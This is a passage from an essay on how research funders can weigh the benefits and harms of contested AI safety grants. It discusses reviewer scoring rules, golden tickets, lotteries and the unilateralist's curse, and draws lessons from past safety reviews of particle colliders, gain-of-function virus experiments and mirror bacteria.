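Large contested projects are also too few for their risks to average out. The Resolution grant equaled almost half of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety and related work in all of 2025. AI projects are connected in ways that ordinary grants often are not, because every developer can use a method that one group publishes. Franzoni and Veugelers note that even in ordinary science, it is hard to tell how correlated research projects are.

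When nobody knows how valuable an idea is, a small grant can be a good way to find out, because the funder can stop if the idea fails and continue if it works. Azoulay and Greenblatt rely on this when they argue for more tolerance in new fields. But stopping doesn't help once a dangerous method is public, so if nobody knows how much harm a project could do, the funder has a reason to wait or to learn more by safer means.

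Grant terms that help ambitious scientists need some care for the same reason. A grant that runs for many years without requiring early results gives a mathematician time to think, but if it goes to a group that runs thousands of AI agents, it could also leave the funder unaware of a growing danger. A funder can avoid this by requiring prompt reports of security failures, while still not requiring early discoveries.

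A funder need not refuse every project that might cause harm. A project that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points in one way and raises it by one in another is worth funding if the estimates are right, because refusing it would leave people in more danger. The funder has to compare the two effects, and tolerance for failure doesn't help it do that.

### Too cautious about failure and blind to harm

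A committee that avoids bold projects out of ordinary caution might still screen out some dangerous ones by accident. Work that changes a field is more likely to have effects nobody planned, and the riskier NIH grants that won renewal led to more use in patents. In AI, capability spillover happens through use by companies.

This caution would be a poor filter for projects that could harm others, though. A team that has spent years making AI training more efficient, and asks for money to continue, would score low on pivoting and probably on standing out. Its plan would look feasible, and Franzoni and Veugelers cite an analysis in which reviewers gave a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact. Yet developers could use the team's results directly to build more powerful systems. A group of mathematicians new to AI might propose an unusual way to prove that a system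 is safe. They would look much riskier, so a panel could reject them and fund the training team.

A funder can avoid this by asking reviewers separately about the chance of success, the size of the benefit, the chance of harm and the size of the harm. The invented examples below put a money value on each result and leave out the cost of the grant.

| Project | Chance of success | Benefit | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected balance |
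|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theory of how networks learn | 2% | $500 million | close to 0 | none likely | +$10 million |
| Better test of a chatbot's honesty | 80% | $12.5 million | close to 0 | none likely | +$10 million |
| Tool for agents that improve AI systems | 80% | $12.5 million | 0.5% | $10 billion | −$40 million |
| Automated safety research, according to a supporter | 10% | $10 billion | 5% | $10 billion | +$500 million |
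| Automated safety research, according to a critic | 5% | $10 billion | 10% | $10 billion | −$500 million |

A single score for impact would not separate the first three projects. Splitting that score into chance and value, as Franzoni and Stephan suggest, would separate the theory from the honesty test. The tool and the honesty test would still score the same, and only the questions about harm would distinguish them.

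The last two rows describe one contested project. The supporter and the critic agree about what is at stake, and their estimates of each probability differ by only five percentage points, but they reach opposite conclusions. A funder should expect gaps of that size, given how much reviewers disagree about ordinary proposals. It should therefore use the final column to see which estimate the dispute depends on, rather than treat it as a decision.

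The funder also needs separate estimates of how large the harm could be and how likely it is. A 10 percent chance of a $10 million data leak and a 0.01 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster each have an expected cost of $1 million. The applicant could perhaps insure against the leak and compensate the victims, but no research group could do that for the disaster.

Questions about harm could make reviewers more timid. Panel members already tend to look for what could go wrong, and a reviewer who dislikes a strange proposal could call it dangerous. Applicants might also learn to hide dangers, because if panels deduct points for every danger admitted, the most candid applicants will score worst. Early-career applicants who were rejected by the European Research Council but could still reapply went on to produce less novel work than the winners, apparently because they had learned what panels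 reward.

A funder can reduce both problems by asking reviewers to explain how the harm would reach people outside the project, and by not penalising applicants merely for describing a danger. For most proposals, this explanation would be short. A reviewer who objects to the odd mathematics project would have to say how a faulty proof could hurt anyone, and might reasonably answer that a developer could believe it.

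## Should a funder follow the average, the champion, the objector or a lottery?

A funder that asks several reviewers about success and harm will get different answers and needs a rule for turning them into one decision. The choice of rule can determine which project gets funded. Suppose five reviewers score three projects from 1 to 10, and the funder can pay for only one.

| Project | Scores | Average |
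|---|---|---|
| A, with one champion | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5.0 |
| B, which everyone quite likes | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 |
| C, with one objector | 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 6.6 |

A funder that follows the average funds C. If any one champion can get a project funded, A is funded. If any reviewer can block a project by scoring it below 3, C is blocked and B has the higher average of the other two. A funder that thinks the averages are too close to mean much could draw lots.

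### Golden tickets and programme officers

Large agencies such as NIH usually average reviewers' scores, which tends to favour projects that nobody dislikes. Some funders rescue projects like A with golden tickets, which let one reviewer have a proposal funded against the panel's view.

Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has offered such tickets in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. The foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) describes a panel of 21 reviewers who never meet and have no ties to Danish research institutions. Three of them independently rate each anonymous application. Each reviewer may cast one "decisive vote", and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. In a review form (2022), the foundation tells reviewers to use the vote with great care.

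Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that it matters when reviewers use their tickets. Those who use one before they know their colleagues' opinions may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Those who wait until after a discussion can avoid that, but may lose their nerve when they learn that everyone else dislikes the proposal. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany also uses tickets in some of its programmes.

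The US National Science Foundation (NSF) may be the next funder to adopt golden tickets. Its 2027 budget request proposed an office to study research funding and named golden tickets as one idea to pursue (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*). The agency's technology directorate is already piloting them, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*.

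A programme officer with full discretion can fund a proposal regardless of its scores, which is like having an unlimited supply of golden tickets. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds energy technology for the US government, asks outside experts to score every full proposal. A programme director then recommends which ones to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Of the 165 completed projects they examined, 55 percent would not have been funded if the agency had followed the average score.

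The directors funded proposals with higher average scores more often, but when two proposals had the same average, they tended to choose the one with more divided scores. They also paid more attention to champions than to objectors. Each extra point in a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of funding. The lowest score made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the highest.

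The projects that directors chose despite low scores did about as well as the others on early measures such as publications, patents and private investment. The study covers only the agency's first few years, and it can't show how the rejected proposals would have done. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. Still, there is no sign that the directors' freedom made the agency's results much worse. But a failed battery project mostly wastes money, and disregarding an objector would be much more dangerous if the objection were about harm to outsiders.

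Other officials have been more reluctant. NSF's programme directors could spend up to 5 percent of the agency's budget on exploratory grants but spent about 0.6 percent, according to the Good Science Project's newsletter. They also made little use of the programme that replaced these grants, apparently because they felt uneasy without reviewers to back them up.

### How people respond to divided scores

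Many scientists see some disagreement as a good sign. In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked 313 biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants to act as funders. The scientists ranked projects with real titles and abstracts but randomly assigned scores from imaginary reviewers. The average score mattered most by far. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the chance that a scientist chose a project by 18 percentage points, from a base of 33 percent. The same increase in the variance of the scores added 1.8 points.

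Scientists preferred divided scores more strongly when the project was close to their own field. In a separate experiment with 250 scientists, participants who had to cut their budgets tended to drop the projects with divided scores. Carson and colleagues estimate that a funder with a tight budget would change about 5 percent of its decisions if it followed the scientists' preferences, or 10 percent if it followed the specialists' preferences. The experiment measured scientists' preferences, so it doesn't show that projects with divided scores turn out better.

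In that experiment, a very bad score hurt a project about as much as a very good one helped it. But *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) found that criticism had more influence than praise. Its experiments took place in two real medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own. Those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points.

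The difference is less certain than those figures suggest. Evaluators who had given very high scores could not see higher ones, and the reverse was true for very low scores. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up. The gap was wider, at 0.91 down and 0.51 up, when the researchers compared the same evaluator's responses to different proposals. Evaluators probably do respond more strongly to criticism, but how much more depends on the method.

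Carson's participants had no earlier score to defend, which may explain why they treated good and bad scores alike. Lane's evaluators had already given scores, and those who learned that others were harsher often looked again for weaknesses they had missed. A funder that shows reviewers each other's scores before averaging them may therefore give the objector extra weight without meaning to. That is a drawback if the objection is only that a bold project might fail, but a second look by the other reviewers could be useful if the objection is about danger.

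### A test of the lone champion

The case for golden tickets depends on a lone champion having noticed something valuable that the average hides. Wang tested that idea in September 2026, using the same 10,625 rejected ICLR papers to compare the average with other ways of choosing extra papers. As before, the outcome was later citations, counted over two years.

To imitate a golden ticket, Wang measured the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, then adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. A paper with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 would rank high, while one with 6, 5, 5 and 4 would rank low, though both average 5. The table shows the results when each rule could add a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted.

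| Papers added | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most divided scores | 1.9 points higher | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually strong supporter | 1.1 points lower | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers with the best averages ended up 7.75 percentile points above papers with one strong supporter (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09), a modest advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations. Choosing papers with one strong supporter did about as well as drawing lots. Wang treated two rules as equivalent if they differed by less than five points, and this comparison met that standard. With half as many extra places, the estimate was too uncertain to meet it.

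Ranking papers by their highest score, which favors those with a champion, worked well, but the advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average score. Papers with a very high score usually have a good average too. Wang also matched pairs of papers with the same average, year and number of reviewers, in which only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance level. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the difference in citations was only 0.17 percentile points.

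This is good evidence against assuming that a lone champion is right, but the study didn't test real golden tickets. The papers were finished, whereas grant reviewers judge plans. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it because of knowledge that the scores don't capture. Citation records were missing for many papers, and Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results. The study also compared average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes.

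Citations also don't measure harm. A paper that showed developers how to build more dangerous systems might be cited very often, so it would count as a success by this measure.

The published study of Villum's tickets relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk. Better evidence may take years to collect. Feliciani notes that very few projects win only because of a ticket, so a funder needs many rounds before it can compare results. Still, chances to use tickets do seem common. In data Wang cites from part of a Swiss competition, 22 percent of the 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who had voted above the funding line.

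### When to draw lots

A partial lottery is a random draw among proposals that have passed a quality check. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a partial lottery for one of its schemes. Franzoni and Veugelers also list the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy as funders that draw lots, either to choose among good proposals or to break ties.

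The main reason to use a lottery is that reviewers often disagree. If another set of reviewers would have ranked two proposals in the opposite order, chance is already deciding between them. An open draw costs less than more rounds of review, and nobody can influence it. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the lottery by about two to one. Scientists in another survey rejected purely random funding but accepted a draw after peer review.

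In Wang's results, the average score still helped to pick out better papers among those the conference had rejected, so a funder should draw lots only among proposals whose scores are too close to separate.

A lottery is as likely to pick a dangerous project as a harmless one, so the funder has to remove dangerous projects before the draw.

### The unilateralist's curse

A champion's mistake about a project's danger may hurt many people, whereas a mistake about its merit wastes a grant. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

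*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why well-meaning people can do harm when any one of them can act alone. Everyone makes mistakes in judging whether an action is good, and the person who acts is usually the one who rates it most highly. The more people who could act, the more likely one of them has made a large mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

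Suppose five evaluators judge a project whose true value is −1, meaning it does more harm than good. Each evaluator's estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator supports the project if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. Each evaluator has a 15.9 percent chance of making an error that large.

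If one supporter is enough, the funder avoids the harmful project only when all five evaluators oppose it, which has a probability of 0.841⁵, or 42 percent. The funder therefore pays for the project 58 percent of the time. If the funder follows the average, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1/√5, or 0.447. An error of at least +1 is then 2.24 standard deviations or more, which happens 1.3 percent of the time. If all five evaluators must support the project, the chance of funding it is 0.159⁵, or 0.01 percent.

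The same method gives the chance of approving a good project, one with a true value of +1. The table's last column shows the chance of approving the harmful project when half the variance of each evaluator's error comes from a mistake they all share.

| Rule | Harmful project approved | Good project approved | Harmful project approved, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 58% | almost 100% | 41% |
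| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 11% |
| Average above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% | 9.8% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% | 1.5% |

Averaging works very well when errors are independent, because it rejects nearly all projects like the harmful one and still accepts nearly all the good ones. Letting one supporter decide funds hardly any more good projects and makes a harmful grant about 45 times as likely.

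### When evaluators share the same mistake

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between evaluators. If five evaluators share half their error variance, the variance of the average's error is 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6, compared with 0.2 when their errors are independent. The chance of funding the harmful project rises from 1.3 to 9.8 percent. Even an unlimited number of evaluators would lower it only to 7.9 percent, because the shared error would remain.

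Shared mistakes are likely in a small field like AI safety. Five evaluators might all rely on one paper's claim that a method can't help anyone build stronger AI. If that claim is wrong, a funder gains very little by asking five more people who believe it.

### Several funders who can each pay alone

Several funders can create the same problem even if none of them uses golden tickets. Suppose four funders each assess a project worth −1, with independent errors like those above. If any of them can pay for the project alone, there is a 50 percent chance that at least one will.

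If only one funder is willing to pay for a project, that suggests it has made an unusually optimistic mistake. Each funder should therefore set a higher threshold than it would if it were the only possible funder. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true values of projects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two parties, or above 1 when there are four.

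If the four funders raise their threshold to 1, the chance that any of them funds the harmful project falls from 50 to 9 percent. A good project worth +1 would still have a 94 percent chance of getting money from at least one of them.

Funders often refuse projects for reasons unrelated to danger, so a funder can learn more if the others tell it, in confidence, how likely they thought serious harm was. Funders could also agree to decide on a contested project by a majority vote of those able to pay for it, or to let one of them decide for all. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting, though it would ignore everyone else's judgement.

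A vote among funders would leave out most of the people whom a dangerous project could hurt. It could also be biased towards the project, because people who thought such work too dangerous to support may never have become funders of it. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems for votes in general but don't resolve them.

The curse is stronger when more funders could pay for a project. It was probably weak for Resolution's $160 million, because few others could have supplied that much. It is stronger for a $100,000 grant to develop a method that anyone could copy, since dozens of donors could afford it. It will also get stronger for large projects if new wealth from AI companies creates more donors who can give $100 million or more.

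AI safety funders share donors and advisers, so they are less independent than the four funders in the example. This makes it less likely that one of them will fund a dangerous project while the others see the danger, but more likely that they will all miss it.

The main objection is that many great advances came from people who acted against prevailing opinion. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

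AI safety funders are short of staff, which already leaves good projects without money. If every funder deferred to the others on every grant, even more would go unfunded. This is a good reason not to require agreement on ordinary grants, but a weaker reason to let one optimist fund a project that others think could cause a catastrophe, because many useful projects can be funded later but some harms can't be reversed.

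### What an objector should be able to do

Giving every evaluator a veto lets the most pessimistic one decide, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. In the worked case, five evaluators with vetoes would block 58 percent of good projects, and ten would block 82 percent. Although this rule looks the safest, it leaves everyone outside the blocked projects in more danger if those projects would have made AI safer.

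Vetoes also invite strategic objections. A research group might call a competitor's work dangerous, or an AI company might try to block a project that could lead to criticism of its products. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. Some vetoes probably reflect national interests, but the countries casting them often appeal to the common good.

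A majority vote prevents one person from blocking a project, but it can overrule the only person who has noticed a danger. Suppose a project has an expected benefit of $50 million and could cause a disaster costing $10 billion. Four assessors put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, and a fifth puts it at 10 percent. The majority would approve the grant because their estimate implies an expected harm of $10 million. Averaging the five probabilities gives 2.08 percent, or an expected harm of $208 million, so the funder should refuse unless it can resolve the disagreement.

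The average of the probabilities is the better guide here, because it weighs the fifth assessor's warning in proportion to the possible loss. But it lets an assessor who exaggerates strongly influence the result. If the fifth assessor said 50 percent, the expected harm would exceed $1 billion, and almost no project would be approved.

A funder can limit this power by letting an objector force a second assessment but not refuse the grant. In the worked case, suppose the first five evaluators' average must be above zero. If any of them objects, five new evaluators judge the project, and their average must also be above zero. If the evaluators' errors are independent, this rule would keep most of the protection of a veto, approving 0.03 percent of projects like the harmful one and 98 percent of projects like the good one.

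This takes extra work, since more than half of the good projects would need a second panel. The protection also depends on finding people who don't share the first panel's mistakes. If one shared mistake accounted for half the variance of all ten evaluators' errors, the funder would still approve about 6 percent of harmful projects.

A funder can be much less strict about the risk that a project will fail. It can use average scores to discard weak proposals, then draw lots among those it can't separate. It can also try giving reviewers a few golden tickets. Wang's results suggest that these won't improve the average project, but they could produce an occasional breakthrough, and if a project fails, the funder loses at most the grant.

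Golden tickets and lotteries should apply only to projects that have passed a separate check for harm. Otherwise a champion excited about a project's promise could overrule the one reviewer who noticed that it might hurt people. The funder should also set a deadline for any second assessment, so that a rival can't delay a useful project indefinitely.

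## How have other sciences judged projects that critics called dangerous?

Physicists and biologists have run separate checks for harm on projects that critics said could kill millions of people or destroy the Earth. Three of these disputes lasted long enough to show how the checks worked.

| | Particle colliders | Virus experiments | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | a magazine reader, then the press | scientists, after flu experiments in 2011 | biologists, some of whom had hoped to build the bacteria |
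| Who paid for or arranged the review | the laboratories that ran the colliders | the US agency that funded the experiments | the scientists themselves, with some help from charitable funders |
| Who did it | physicists | a consultancy and a federal advisory board | 38 scientists from several fields |
| What they concluded | the colliders were safe | a small share of experiments needed extra review | nobody should create the bacteria |
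| Main criticism | nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable | funders were overseeing their own research | the alarm was early and the evidence incomplete |

### A collider on Long Island

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* raised the possibility that it could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reassuring reply, but mentioned another imaginable disaster, in which the collider produced a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the ordinary matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), his reply seems to have started the fear of strangelets.

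Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to assess the risk. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they saw no reason to delay the collider. They argued that a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, would be dangerous only if strange matter was stable, strangelets lasted long enough, the collider could make one, and it had a negative charge. They thought each of these conditions unlikely.

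They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. A second panel, at the European laboratory CERN, used evidence from exploding stars instead. If collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do.

Both arguments had a gap. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. A strangelet made in space might decay before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues replied that neither gap made a disaster more likely, and that their case rested mainly on well-tested theory.

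The reviewers were not neutral, since CERN was planning experiments similar to Brookhaven's and physicists at both laboratories had a reason to want them declared safe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay at RHIC, Brookhaven's collider, could have benefited CERN, its competitor. The CERN panel nevertheless reached the same conclusion as Brookhaven's, which counts against simple national or institutional bias.

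### How small a risk is small enough?

The CERN panel calculated that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. The leader of the CERN panel called this kind of multiplication "absurd".

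Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. If current physics is right, the true risk is zero. He objected that the physicists had presented the limits as reassuring by themselves. The CERN panel even wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one.

The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed such statements and declined to specify an acceptable risk in the revised review. Kent believed that the US government had based its approval of the experiments partly on the first version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

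Kent looked for a better standard in British rules for nuclear waste. These required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident that might kill about five people until it was below one in a million per year. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent limit for destroying the Earth would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter.

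Some physicists objected that Kent had ignored the benefits of the research. He partly accepted this, but replied that a laboratory relying on the benefits should say that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the result.

### When the safety argument is wrong

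A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is far smaller than the chance that a physicist has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. Multiplying the last two figures gives a risk of one in a million from a flawed argument. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

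A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. The CERN panel's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing an error.

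Experts can also leave something out of a calculation that is otherwise right. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

The RHIC argument had an important flaw that the reviewers missed. In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reviewers' conclusion held.

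Critics raised similar fears about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) after theorists suggested it might produce black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who worked at CERN, answered with a series of arguments, each covering a way in which the earlier ones might fail. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that became trapped in the Earth. If they lasted and were neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

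Giddings and Mangano didn't publish a probability, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). By the formula above, the exact figure doesn't matter, because any realistic chance of a mistake is far larger.

Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed more analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They said that nobody had argued it was that low. It may well be, since most mistakes in a safety argument don't create a danger, and the one in the RHIC argument didn't. But the reviewers didn't make that argument. Neither collider has caused a disaster, as both the reviewers and their critics expected.

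### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" experiments said the work would help people recognise dangerous strains in nature. Other scientists feared that an accident could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

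NIH, which had paid for the ferret experiments, hired a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits. A federal biosecurity advisory board used the results and concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments needed extra oversight. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and set up a committee to review the most dangerous proposals before funding. The committee reviewed only a handful in the following years. Critics complained that its members were anonymous and that the funding agency decided which proposals they saw.

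A White House policy of May 2024 extended the reviews to more kinds of research and was due to take effect a year later. But in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and told agencies to suspend or review work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

The replacement policy came in July 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that it bans federal funding for seven categories of research, including work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. The policy appears to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules covered only particular groups. An independent board takes over review from the funding agencies, which answers one of the main criticisms of the old system. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life science grants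 for up to five years.

Even supporters of tighter control were uneasy about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought it could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports experts' fears that restricting carefully regulated research would leave the world less prepared for outbreaks.

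Their concern about vague wording has some support. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, and Huxiu reports that these remain on hold under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work involved antibodies and did not directly involve altering a pathogen.

The rules were still incomplete in late 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to publish detailed instructions. NIH was separately revising its general laboratory safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research, and invited responses until 19 October.

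The July policy also applies only to research with federal funding. The government wants to manage the risks of privately funded work too, but needs Congress to pass a law to do so. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the same gap in rules meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA.

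### Bacteria that nobody has built

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and immune systems and predators might not recognise it.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the foundation awarded $4 million that year to researchers who wanted to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders also supported related work.

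Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the biosecurity group at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, suggested investigating the danger of mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose biosecurity work included mirror life.

Esvelt was one of 38 scientists who published a warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a technical report of about 300 pages. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) argued that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. The scientists thought drugs and other countermeasures could protect only a fraction of what was at risk. They also saw few benefits in creating mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.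 They recommended that funders publicly refuse to support attempts to create the bacteria unless strong evidence of safety emerged.

Most of the group had doubted the danger at first, and some had hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Their warning went against their own research interests, which makes it more credible than one from people who would lose nothing by giving it.

Some funders then did as they asked. Renaissance Philanthropy, a US organisation that runs science programmes for donors, published the statement "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms" in November 2025. The US government's policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for mirror life. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports secondhand that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also refuses to fund it. Sloan had made a small grant in 2024 for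 scientists to discuss the threat. The UK's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

Not every biologist shares the alarm about mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, who engineers synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that the bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He also doubted the value of a warning so far ahead of the technology, which may be 10 to 30 years away. *Mirror Life* summarises an essay by Alexander Titus, who argues that imagined disasters in biotechnology have repeatedly led to calls for bans, and that the disasters never came.

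Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more worried than Ellington but agrees that some of the evidence is missing. Early simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It is less certain whether immune systems would fail to detect them, and Fady told Ireland that researchers could test this without building a mirror bacterium. His organisation has drawn up a list of such experiments, with grants to pay for them.

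People also disagree about which research to allow. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins, could make drug production easier but would be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, while others would allow it outside a cell. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference broadly agreed that nobody should create mirror life. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* complains that they reached no consensus on dangerous virus research, which scientists can already do.

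That contrast is a reason not to draw too strong a lesson from the funders' refusals to support work on mirror bacteria. The scientists behind the warning don't believe that anyone is now trying to make the bacteria, so a funder that refuses gives up very little. But laboratories, careers and possible medical benefits depend on virus research, and about fifteen years of argument over it have not produced stable rules.

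### What carries over to AI projects

A contested AI project resembles the virus experiments more than the other two cases. Its supporters say it will help prevent a disaster, its critics say it could cause one, and people are already doing similar work. A funder has to compare the danger of funding the project with the danger of not funding it, and can't settle the matter as Adamala and colleagues did, by showing that the benefits are small and available by other means.

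The collider reviewers had advantages that AI researchers lack. They could use well-tested physical theory to work out what collisions could produce, and cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Nobody has a comparable theory of what very capable AI systems will do, and no such system has occurred in nature. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny. It argues that when good statistics are lacking, people managing risks often have to use rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

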